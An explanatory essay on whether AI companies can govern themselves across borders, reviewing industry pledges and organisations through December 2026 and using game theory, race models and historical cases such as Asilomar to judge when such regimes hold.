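# How AI companies can govern themselves across borders, and why such regimes succeed or fail

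## What a self-governance regime is and which ones AI companies have

Under industry self-regulation, companies write the rules for their own conduct, monitor whether members follow them and deal with those who don't. American stockbrokers, lawyers and advertisers all practise some form of it, often under light supervision by a government agency. Supporters point out that people inside an industry know the technology and can change a rule without waiting for a legislature. Critics point out that the companies have a conflict of interest, because hiding a breach may be cheaper in the short run than correcting it.

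AI companies have made joint promises about their conduct since 2016, including three in the last months of 2026. On September 29, leaders of six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that President Donald Trump said AI firms should police themselves. Most of the signatories are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

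Whether AI companies can police themselves depends on what they have set up. People use "self-regulation" to describe both a document that companies have signed and an organisation that can inspect its members' records and expel members. A stricter term is useful because these two can't be relied on in the same way.

### Five jobs

A self-governance regime is a set of common rules that companies adopt for themselves, together with a way to set the rules, decide who is a member, check what members do, penalise breaches and revise the rules. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms, writes rules of conduct, vets firms before admitting them, inspects their records, fines or expels offenders, and amends its rulebook as markets change.

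Setting rules means agreeing on a text precise enough that an outsider could tell whether a company has broken it. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague, because almost any conduct fits it. A promise to hire an outside auditor is just precise enough, because an outsider could tell whether the company has hired one, though it doesn't specify how good the audit must be.

Deciding membership means deciding who can join and who can be expelled. A scheme that admits any company will appeal most to those that need its good reputation to shield them from criticism, which economists call adverse selection. Members also have little reason to fear breaking the rules if they can't be expelled.

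Checking means that someone other than the responsible managers finds out what a company did. Much of the relevant conduct in AI happens out of public sight, such as training models, using unreleased models inside the company, and keeping test results private. Customers can see some failures in a finished product, but they can't see whether the developer skipped a test.

Penalties are meant to discourage free riding, which is benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any. If five companies delay their releases for testing and a sixth does not, the sixth gains customers and still benefits from any public trust the other five earn. A penalty, such as bad publicity, a fine, suspension or the loss of a contract, has to take away enough of that gain to deter free riding.

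Revising the rules is the job that a regime's founders most easily forget. AI models change within months, and a test that suited one generation may be useless for evaluating the next. But a procedure for revising rules also lets members loosen them, so it matters who can vote on changes and whether the public can see them.

Several organisations can share the work of a self-governance regime. An industry body could write the rules while private auditors check compliance and large customers penalise breaches by taking their business elsewhere. Together they form a regime if someone has each job and the jobs connect. An auditor's finding, for example, has little effect unless it reaches someone with the power to act on it.

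### What falls short of a regime, and what goes beyond it

A company's internal policy comes closest to being a self-governance regime without being one. Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the model capabilities that call for particular tests and safeguards. A framework can be detailed and demanding, but the company that wrote it can rewrite it, and no competitor has agreed to follow it. Even if every developer had one, these would still be separate policies.

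In a pledge, several companies make the same promise together, usually at a public event. A regime, unlike a pledge, has someone whose job is to receive and investigate complaints from employees or rivals who suspect that a company has broken its word. Under a pledge, they can only go to the press. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, argued in February 2025 that governments should have turned the voluntary promises from earlier AI summits into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results. Her proposal would replace pledges with law, without a self-governance regime in between.

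A technical standard is an agreed method, such as a way to measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon. It specifies how to do something, but not who must do it. Regimes need standards because audits that use different methods are hard to compare. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the White House accord provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, and leaves standards to later meetings among the companies.

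Under co-regulation, industry and government divide the five jobs between them, or the industry does the work while a public agency supervises. FINRA is an example, since American law requires most brokerage firms to join it and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a private body that sets reliability rules for the power grid, has a similar federal supervisor under a 2005 law. FINRA's legal backing makes it a less useful model for AI companies. Expulsion from FINRA is an effective penalty because an expelled firm generally cannot do business with the public, and no voluntary association can impose that on its members. Purely private regimes, with no public agency behind them, are fairly rare.

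Law, finally, binds companies that never agreed to it, and courts and public agencies enforce it.

Two of the 2026 arrangements don't fit neatly into these categories because governments also signed them. Trump signed the White House accord and called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord is not co-regulation, because the government hosted it without taking on any of the five jobs. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The government's role could change, since Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, though he did not explain how it would work. The signatories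 also accept in the accord that it may make sense to write its steps into law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length.

The Paris Call of November 2026 leans further towards co-regulation. Its text (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The clause describes co-regulation in countries that have such standards and an agency to apply them, but in countries with neither, signatories have no national standards to comply with yet.

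### Why companies might reach further than a government

A regime is transnational when it operates in several countries through private organisations and contracts, without a treaty between states. Its members can all come from one country. All six companies in the White House accord are American, but people all over the world use the models they promise to control.

In *Transnational Corporations and Global Governance*, the sociologist Tim Bartley describes three roles that companies have played in cross-border rules. They have supported some international rules and sometimes drafted them. The chief executives of twelve American companies, including General Electric, Merck and Monsanto, essentially devised the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property in the 1980s and 1990s. Companies have inhibited other rules, working to defeat or weaken those on labour, the environment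 and health. They have also provided rules directly, by pushing standards for safety, sustainability and human rights through their supply chains.

The provider's role is the one that matters for a self-governance regime. Companies such as Nike, Apple and Ikea rely on independent manufacturers in many countries. The buyer writes a safety requirement into the purchase contract, and a factory abroad must meet it or lose the order. The buyer needs only the supplier's consent and can offer its business in return. A government that wanted the same result would have to persuade the factory's own government or stop the goods at its border.

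AI developers have a comparable channel to their customers. A developer trains a model once and sells access to it over the internet in many countries. A safeguard in the model, or a condition in the contract with a business customer, applies wherever the product is sold unless the developer chooses to vary it by location. If a handful of developers adopted the same safeguard, it could reach users in many countries without their governments passing a law.

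The companies keep that reach only as long as they dominate the market. Bartley recounts how American cotton producers, with their government and the big merchants, made the American system for grading cotton the world's standard. Chinese rivals later grew strong enough to contest it and promote their own, and the merchants had to look for a compromise. An AI regime would face the same pressure from any capable developer outside it, since customers who dislike the rules could switch to that developer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also weaken the companies' reach, because once a user has a copy, the developer no longer controls access to it and the user may be able to strip out the safeguards. Developers in the Paris Call acknowledge that risk but also want to preserve the benefits of open models for research.

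Bartley also warns against looking at only one of a company's roles. A company may provide rules across borders while working to prevent stricter public ones. Signing a voluntary text is therefore weak evidence of what a company wants from governments, and anyone judging a regime also has to look at its members' lobbying.

### The arrangements so far

Seven joint arrangements make up most of the record up to December 2026:

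- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation in which companies, academics and advocacy groups work out guidance on the responsible use of AI.
- July 2023: Seven American companies gave the White House, then under President Joe Biden, voluntary commitments on testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content.
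- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies from several countries promised at an AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards.
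- November 2026: Nine governments and nine companies, by the Dutch government's list, signed the declaration that the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on evaluating models and sharing warnings of incidents.
- December 2026: The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles, ten general principles that grew out of a meeting between King Charles III and AI leaders.

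The membership of these arrangements only partly overlaps. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the accord, and the company then signed the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed the White House accord but, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted, not the Paris Call. No arrangement requires its members to join another, so a company can choose the text that suits it.

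The Partnership and the Forum are the only two that are organisations able to decide whom to admit. They can also update their guidance as the technology changes, but neither has the job of enforcing it on members. The Partnership's breadth has not made up for the lack of enforcement. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned from it in October 2020, partly because it had not seen the Partnership change the attitude of member companies.

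The White House accord goes further than a general call for responsibility because it requires each company to have an outside auditor. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. None of the accord's four layers of control gives rival signatories or the public a right to see the auditor's findings. The companies' promise to meet regularly is the part of the accord most likely to develop further, because they could use the meetings to set common standards and later revise them.

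The Dumfries House Principles are at the other end. Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). The companies signed no formal document, according to Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος*, so the Principles have supporters but no members. Their drafters also did not set out to build a regime. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the stated aim is to frame human values and limits for judging later choices, and explicitly not to prescribe a regulatory system.

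By the definition above, AI companies had no complete self-governance regime in December 2026. They had two standing organisations without binding rules, four pledges and a statement of principles. The most common gap is the penalty, as none of the seven specifies what happens to a company that breaks its word. In the table, "in part" means that an arrangement leaves the job to each company, does it without binding anyone, or only promises to do it later.

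| Arrangement | Sets rules | Decides membership | Checks conduct | Penalises breaches | Revises rules | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | In part: non-binding guidance | Yes | No | No | In part: updates guidance | Standing organisation |
| White House commitments (2023) | Yes | No | In part: outside testing of models | No | No | Pledge |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | In part: shared good practice | Yes | No | No | In part: updates guidance | Standing organisation |
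| Seoul commitments (2024) | In part: each company writes its own framework | No | In part: companies publish their frameworks | No | In part: each company may change its approach and explain why | Pledge |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Yes | No | In part: each company engages its own auditor | No | In part: regular meetings on standards | Pledge, with the beginnings of a regime |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | In part: common framework still to come | No: open to new signatories | In part: independent evaluation "where appropriate" | No | In part: promises evaluation methods that keep pace with models | Pledge by companies and governments |
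| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | In part: general principles | No: no company signed | No | No | No | Statement of principles |

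## Working out whether companies gain by cooperating

How much the lack of penalties matters depends on what the companies want to achieve together, because some agreements hold without penalties and others collapse.

You can sort most cases by asking whether a company would keep to an agreement if it were certain that all its competitors would. If so, the companies mostly need to settle the details and reassure one another. If it would rather break the agreement while the others kept it, the companies also need a way to detect cheating and penalize it.

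### Common formats: everyone gains by joining

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with other software, such as searching a company's files or placing an order. The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins* explains that every combination of model and platform needed its own custom connection until a common format existed. Linking five models to twenty tools would take 100 custom connections, but only 25 with a common format, because each model and each tool needs just one.

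Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is such a format, for connecting agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent, a second format, lets agents from different makers work together. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes the two as complementary. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software, launched in December 2025. Agent2Agent moved there in August 2026, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation had 146 member organisations in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and 305 in October, according to a later announcement from the foundation. The members include Huawei as well as American companies.

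Nobody has to police an agreement to share a format, because a company that insisted on a private one would cut its own agents off from everyone else's tools. Companies can still quarrel over which format to adopt, since the company that invented the chosen format gets a head start and the others must rewrite their software. A neutral owner makes the choice easier for those others to accept.

A shared format can sometimes help spread a safety feature. Agent2Agent includes signed "agent cards" that let one agent verify another's identity. If enough businesses refused to deal with unsigned agents, developers would adopt the signature to keep their customers. But this works only for features that the other side can see when it connects, which excludes testing for dangerous abilities. So although the foundation's growth is good evidence that rivals can agree on formats, it is only weak evidence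 that they can restrain one another.

### The cryptography statement: interests mostly align

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reported that the companies are also withholding their methods, restricting access to the research and adding safeguards to their models.

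Some of these steps benefit a company whatever the other does. Anthropic and OpenAI are both moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, which protects each of them even if the other is late. But Anthropic protects little by withholding its attack methods if OpenAI publishes an equivalent attack, so each has reason to hold back as long as the other does too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The players want the same outcome, but there is a risk that one will lose confidence in the other and move first.

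The companies still have some temptation to break their promises, since publishing would bring scientific credit and looser safeguards would please customers who do legitimate security research. The statement also gives outsiders no way to check whether either company keeps its promises. This matters less here than it would in a race, because a leak could expose the leaking company's own systems and customers.

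But the two companies can't rely on secrecy for long. They note in their statement that labs outside the United States are also doing research, and another developer might find the same weaknesses and exploit them. The lasting remedy is to replace the cryptography. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had endorsed a faster switch three days earlier in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

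### Shared reputation: each company gains by cheating

Safety work that takes time is a harder case because it invites free riding. Each developer would most like to skip the tests while its rivals run them.

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) treats an industry's reputation as a commons, a resource that all the companies use and none can keep from the others. When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, they blame the whole industry for one company's accident. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands, other chemical companies' shares fell too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) expects AI developers to face the same problem if one of them causes an accident with as much public impact as the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the United States.

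Companies may knowingly cut safety work even when doing so leaves all of them worse off. In a simple example, each of six firms can save 10 by cutting safety work, but each cut adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost every firm 100. A firm that cuts adds only 5 to its own expected loss, half of what it saves, so it cuts. The expected loss to the industry is 30, because all six firms would suffer. If all six cut, each saves 10 but takes on an extra 30-point chance of losing 100, which leaves it 20 worse off on average than if all had kept up their safety work.

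The problem comes from how the loss is divided. Suppose the accident still costs 600 in total, but 300 falls on the firm that caused it and 60 on each of the others. The firm's own expected loss is now 15, so it keeps up its safety work without any agreement. AI developers are probably somewhere between these cases. People can usually tell which company made a chatbot that gave bad advice, so an ordinary failure mainly hurts that company's reputation. After a catastrophe, legislators would be more likely to restrict every developer, and few outsiders would know how much testing each had done.

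Some firms can gain by cooperating even if the rest of the industry doesn't. If three of the six firms keep up their safety work, each spends 10 and avoids an expected loss of 15, while the other three free ride. Two firms would only break even, so if one of the three left, the other two would have little reason to continue, and the leaver would lose their protection too. Leaving a group of four is more tempting, because the other three would still gain by continuing. Lenox found something similar in the chemical industry's safety programme, where a critical number of firms kept the effort going even though each would have gained by free riding.

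These calculations leave out harm to the public. If each firm saved 35 by cutting, more than the industry's expected loss of 30, six firms that cooperated perfectly would all agree to cut, however much an accident harmed everyone else.

### When the future keeps companies honest

Companies that expect to compete for years can punish a cheat by withdrawing their own cooperation. Take two firms that choose in each period whether to be careful or careless:

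| | Other firm careful | Other firm careless |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm careful** | 3 each | This firm 0, other firm 5 |
| **This firm careless** | This firm 5, other firm 0 | 1 each |

If they choose only once, carelessness pays whatever the other firm does, and both end up with 1.

Now suppose the game goes on indefinitely. Each firm is careful until it discovers that the other has cheated, and careless from then on. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on the next period, so if δ = 0.9, earning 1 next period is worth 0.9 today. Let k be the number of periods before the victim discovers the cheating. A firm that stays careful earns 3 every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat earns 5 for k periods and 1 afterwards, which is worth (5 − 4δ^k)/(1 − δ). Staying careful is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^k, or δ^k ≥ 1/2.

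A firm that cheats gains an extra 2 per period until it is caught and loses 2 per period afterwards, so cooperation holds only if the discounted losses are at least as large as the discounted gains. If the victim detects the cheating after one period, δ must be at least 0.5. If detection takes four periods, the threshold rises to about 0.84, and if it takes twelve, to about 0.94. Slow detection can therefore break an agreement even between fairly patient firms.

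AI developers have a special reason to put little weight on the future. Some believe that one company could gain a decisive lead, so large that rivals would never catch up and their later threats would be empty. Suppose a firm would weigh the next period at 0.95 of the current one if it were sure the rivalry would continue. A 10% chance per period of a decisive lead lowers this weight, δ, to 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. Cooperation still holds, barely, if cheating takes four periods to detect. At a 15% chance, δ falls to about 0.81, and cooperation fails unless the firms can detect cheating within three periods. The temptation to cheat is probably greater than in this example, because cheating also makes a company more likely to win the lead.

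Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two firms that expect each other to be careless can stay careless forever, since neither gains by being careful alone. Punishment also hurts the firm that carries it out, because both firms would earn more by resuming cooperation once cheating is discovered. A firm that expects to be forgiven therefore has less to fear from cheating.

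### Small groups and shared resources

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better than large ones at providing a benefit that all members share. In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to provide the benefit alone. For example, if an accident would cost one of the six firms 250 instead of 100, cutting its own safety work would save it 10 but add 12.5 to its expected losses. That firm would keep up its safety work whatever the others did, and they could free ride on it. Members of a small group also notice when someone stops contributing. Olson thought that large groups, which lack these advantages, need compulsion or a reward that only contributors receive.

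Frontier developers look like a small group, since there are few of them and they follow each other's products closely, although they can't see which tests a rival skipped. But Olson also saw that newcomers help some groups and hurt others. An agreement to share safety research gets better with every company that joins. An agreement to slow down is more like a cartel, because a single capable outsider can take the business that the members give up. Besides having few members, that kind of agreement must include nearly every company that could compete.

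Olson's pessimism about larger groups met its best-known challenge in the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations, with neither state control nor division into private plots. The long-lasting ones tended to meet eight conditions, which AI developers meet only in part:

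| Ostrom's condition | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | In part: the leading developers are easy to name, but newcomers and open models blur the edge |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Uncertain: models change within months, and a chip maker and a model developer bear different costs |
| Users can help to change the rules | In part: companies can, but the public has no vote |
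| Monitors are users themselves or answer to them | Weak: under the White House accord each auditor answers to the company it audits |
| Penalties that start small and rise with repeated breaches | Absent |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Absent |
| Government lets users organise themselves | Largely present, within the limits of competition law |
| Larger systems build on smaller ones | Weak: the existing arrangements overlap but don't connect |

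Companies could fill some of these gaps by writing better rules, but others are harder to fill. Lenox recounts from Ostrom's book that in some New England lobster-fishing communities, fishers cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. A company can't lawfully destroy a rival's property, and competition law limits boycotts. The remaining penalties are those a member accepted when it joined, and it can escape them by leaving.

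The resource also differs. Fish stocks usually decline gradually, so fishers can see the damage, punish a first offence lightly and adjust the rules. An industry's reputation can collapse in a day, and no one recovers from the worst accidents that AI developers warn about. Ostrom's villagers often expected their children to use the same water and land, which in the two-firm game means a δ close to 1. Developers who expect a decisive lead within a few years have a much shorter horizon. Overfishing hurts mainly the fishers, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt mainly people outside the industry. Ostrom's conditions can therefore help us judge whether companies will keep their rules, but not whether those rules are strict enough to protect everyone else.

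### What models of an AI race add

Several researchers have modelled the AI race, and they disagree about whether companies could slow it by themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A number e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

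When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. These results fit Olson's preference for small groups and suggest that shared ownership or joint projects could make a race safer by giving each team a stake in the others' success.

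The model's most surprising result is that the risk for two fully hostile teams rises from 50% to 67% if both know each other's capability. A leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Taken at face value, this is an argument against transparency.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reply that teams in that model choose only once, so none can respond to what it sees. In their own model, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep advancing until disaster is certain. Transparency can do harm in this model too, because when firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

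These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different information. A developer may rush if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it can stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. A regime would do best to reveal who has complied without revealing who is ahead, though an auditor may find it hard to report compliance without also giving away who is ahead.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Taken literally, their answers describe an assurance game, as in the cryptography case, rather than a game in which each company is tempted to cheat. But such answers don't commit a company to anything, and an executive who planned to cheat would give the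 same one.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when each description is right. Two firms can change speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a slower fixed rate, g. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is constant, the outcome depends on where it lies:

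- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** the firms race. This cutoff is the profit growth that both give up by slowing down together, and the danger is too small to justify it.
- **Between the two cutoffs:** the firms may race or may keep pace with safety knowledge, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **Above (1 − g)α:** racing at all costs is no longer stable. This cutoff is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down alone, and the danger now outweighs even that.

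With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A regime can make much difference only between these cutoffs, where it can move the firms from one stable outcome to the other. Detection also matters most there. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead that it keeps after discovery, so cooperation lasts only if cheating is detected within a certain time. The two-firm calculation above makes cooperation look easier to sustain because it assumes that a cheating firm keeps no lead after discovery. Outside evaluators who follow a company's unreleased models could shorten the time to detection.

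Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about voluntary promises. Gan models three labs competing for a commercial prize that favours early arrival, where each lab counts only a third of the shared danger that its speed adds. Racing labs use half their computing power for research and go from automating AI engineering to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profit would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, the chance would fall only to 57%. Making every lab raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% would still leave a 54% chance, partly because the labs would respond by racing harder.

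These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that real labs race because of the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

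Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. This follows largely from the assumption that each lab picks one level of research and sticks to it, so no lab can punish a cheat by speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh allow that response and find that restraint can last. In practice, which conclusion applies depends on whether companies could discover cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), which is about two countries, gives a reason to doubt that they could. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret programme can catch up. In the paper's example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and less than six after two years. Companies that kept buying chips during a pause would face the same problem.

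All of these models also assume the competitors agree on how dangerous the race is. If one developer thinks the hazard is below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff, it will see no reason to slow down, even if detection improves.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's previous choices, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. In a related game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from Domingos and Han, an unsafe move advances a company 1.5 steps and a safe one 1 step. Only the company that takes the risk can suffer the accident, so that game tests the temptation to catch up, not free riding on others' safety. People in an experiment also have far less at stake than a company does. Still, the finding suggests that a regime should worry most about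 the member that is behind.

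## Recognising when a regime can be started

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, but AI companies made no new joint promise for eight months. A shared interest isn't enough to start a regime. Someone has to draft a proposal, win over rivals who suspect a trick, and accept the disadvantages of going first while others wait to see who joins.

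Past cases suggest that a regime is more likely to start when people can see the danger, the threat of regulation is credible, the field is small, gatekeepers can exclude those who refuse, and respected insiders lead.

### Loke's six cases

The five conditions come from Jia Yuan Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a 2021 study for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit research group. Loke collected 20 possible cases from web searches, the academic literature and colleagues, and spent one to two hours on each. Loke scored each case 1, 3 or 5 on three features: whether private researchers or companies led the effort, whether it concerned a technology, and whether it dealt with harm to outsiders. The first two features counted double in the average.

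Loke dropped one of the seven cases that looked reasonably similar to AI development, for lack of information. The remaining six were the physicists' secrecy effort of 1939–40, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, an attempt by nanotechnology companies, and three later efforts in biology, by journals, synthetic biologists and suppliers of artificial DNA. Loke judged the physicists' effort and Asilomar the most successful, and found that both met all or almost all of the five conditions to a high degree.

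Six cases can't prove much. Loke calls the scores highly subjective and notes that many of the cases come from biotechnology. The study also includes only attempts to lead, so it can compare attempts that went well with those that went badly, but it can't show how often the same conditions were present and nobody tried. Five conditions, each present or absent, make 32 possible combinations. Six cases cover at most six of these, so they can't show how much each condition contributed.

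Loke also wanted to score how far the participants' interests conflicted, but an hour of research per case wasn't enough. That omission matters for AI, where commercial rivalry is the main obstacle. The five conditions are still a useful checklist, as long as nobody treats them as a formula.

### A danger that people can see

After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He asked colleagues in several countries to keep related results secret. But in the spring of 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published evidence that fission releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. Other physicists then saw little point in keeping quiet, and the effort collapsed.

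It revived in 1940, when Europe was at war. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and the National Academy of Sciences, with support from journals, organised a programme to filter out sensitive papers. German physicists would have learned from Fermi's result that pure graphite, a form of carbon, could help sustain a chain reaction. Instead, they relied on a misleading measurement of their own and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer, though historians disagree about how much this held them back.

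Szilard made much the same proposal in both years, to mostly the same people, and the biggest change in between was the war. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence that a visible danger matters than a comparison between unrelated industries would be.

But the physicists had an easier task than AI developers. They gave up scientific credit rather than revenue, and the country they feared was outside the agreement, so secrecy hurt the enemy without helping a rival. American AI developers also fear a foreign competitor, but a slowdown would help that competitor catch up.

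Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, is Loke's example of failure. Companies in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe tried to govern it themselves between 2004 and 2007, and Loke links their failure to the relative lack of a visible threat. Another possible explanation is that the field covers products as different as sunscreen and computer chips, so its companies might have struggled to agree on a common rule even after an accident.

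Loke suggests identifying in advance the events that could serve as "fire alarms" for advanced AI, so that people are ready to act when one occurs. Attention fades after an accident, so companies that only then start drafting rules may still be arguing when the pressure has gone.

### A threat that companies can still avert

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that the results might be hazardous. Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues in scientific journals to hold off on certain experiments. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. According to Loke, a large part of the motive was to avoid regulation by outsiders. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, then made the recommendations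 a condition of its grants, so researchers could lose government funding for breaking rules that scientists had largely written.

Scholars call this kind of threat the "shadow of hierarchy". In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied voluntary environmental agreements by European industry and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves.

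The threat of a law should lead companies to start a regime only if the threat is credible and they believe that they can avert it. Suppose the law would cost an industry L. Let p be the chance of the law if the companies do nothing, and q the chance if they set up their own regime, which costs c. As a group, they gain from the regime if c + qL < pL, or c < (p − q)L. With L = 100, p = 60% and q = 20%, they should be willing to spend up to 40. If the regime would not make the law less likely, q is also 60% and the regime is worth nothing to them. If p is only 5%, they should spend at most 5, even on a regime that would certainly prevent the law.

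A company that refuses to join a self-governance regime gets the same relief from regulation as the members, so the threat of regulation alone doesn't end free riding.

Maurer (2017), in *The New Self-Governance*, doubts that threats leave much room for self-governance. He argues that governments seldom coerce an industry into regulating itself, and that when they do, they feel so strongly about the issue that they leave the companies little or no discretion. In the calculation above, q would then fall only if the private rules were about as strict as the law. That would push c up towards L and leave the companies carrying out government policy under their own name.

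His objection is strongest when officials already know which rule they want. At Asilomar, outsiders might have insisted on some kind of control, but they depended on biologists to work out what precautions each experiment needed. Héritier and Eckert likewise note that politicians rely on private expertise in technically complex areas. AI is such an area, so a government could put heavy pressure on developers and still let them decide how to test a model.

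Even a credible threat to legislate can backfire, as Niclas Meyer found in his study of self-regulation in European intermodal transport, which moves goods by a combination of road, rail and ship. Companies considered the European Commission's threat very credible, and public bodies had a fairly high degree of control over the private process, yet the threat proved counterproductive. This could happen if some companies expect to do better under the law than under the private rules, because they then have a reason to let the private talks fail.

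A threat is not always necessary, either. Loke found no threat behind the physicists' secrecy. Maurer describes two regimes that began because governments had failed to act. The Forest Stewardship Council began after talks between rich countries on protecting rainforests collapsed in 1992, and the Marine Stewardship Council began after fishery treaties stalled. Campaigners and large buyers supplied the pressure instead.

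### Few participants, gatekeepers and respected insiders

Szilard could approach many of the leading physicists himself. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Loke cites, thought the small number of recombinant DNA researchers made a voluntary consensus easier in 1975 than it would be in the larger, more commercial field that followed. In a small field, the founders can quickly find out who is willing to join, although the temptation to cheat remains.

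Gatekeepers matter because they can put those who refuse to take part at a disadvantage. In 1940, a physicist who ignored the secrecy programme still needed a journal to publish the paper. Loke reports that synthetic biologists, who design new biological systems, had no comparable gatekeeper and that their effort at self-governance failed. Large customers can also act as gatekeepers, as drug companies did when they pressed their DNA suppliers to screen orders.

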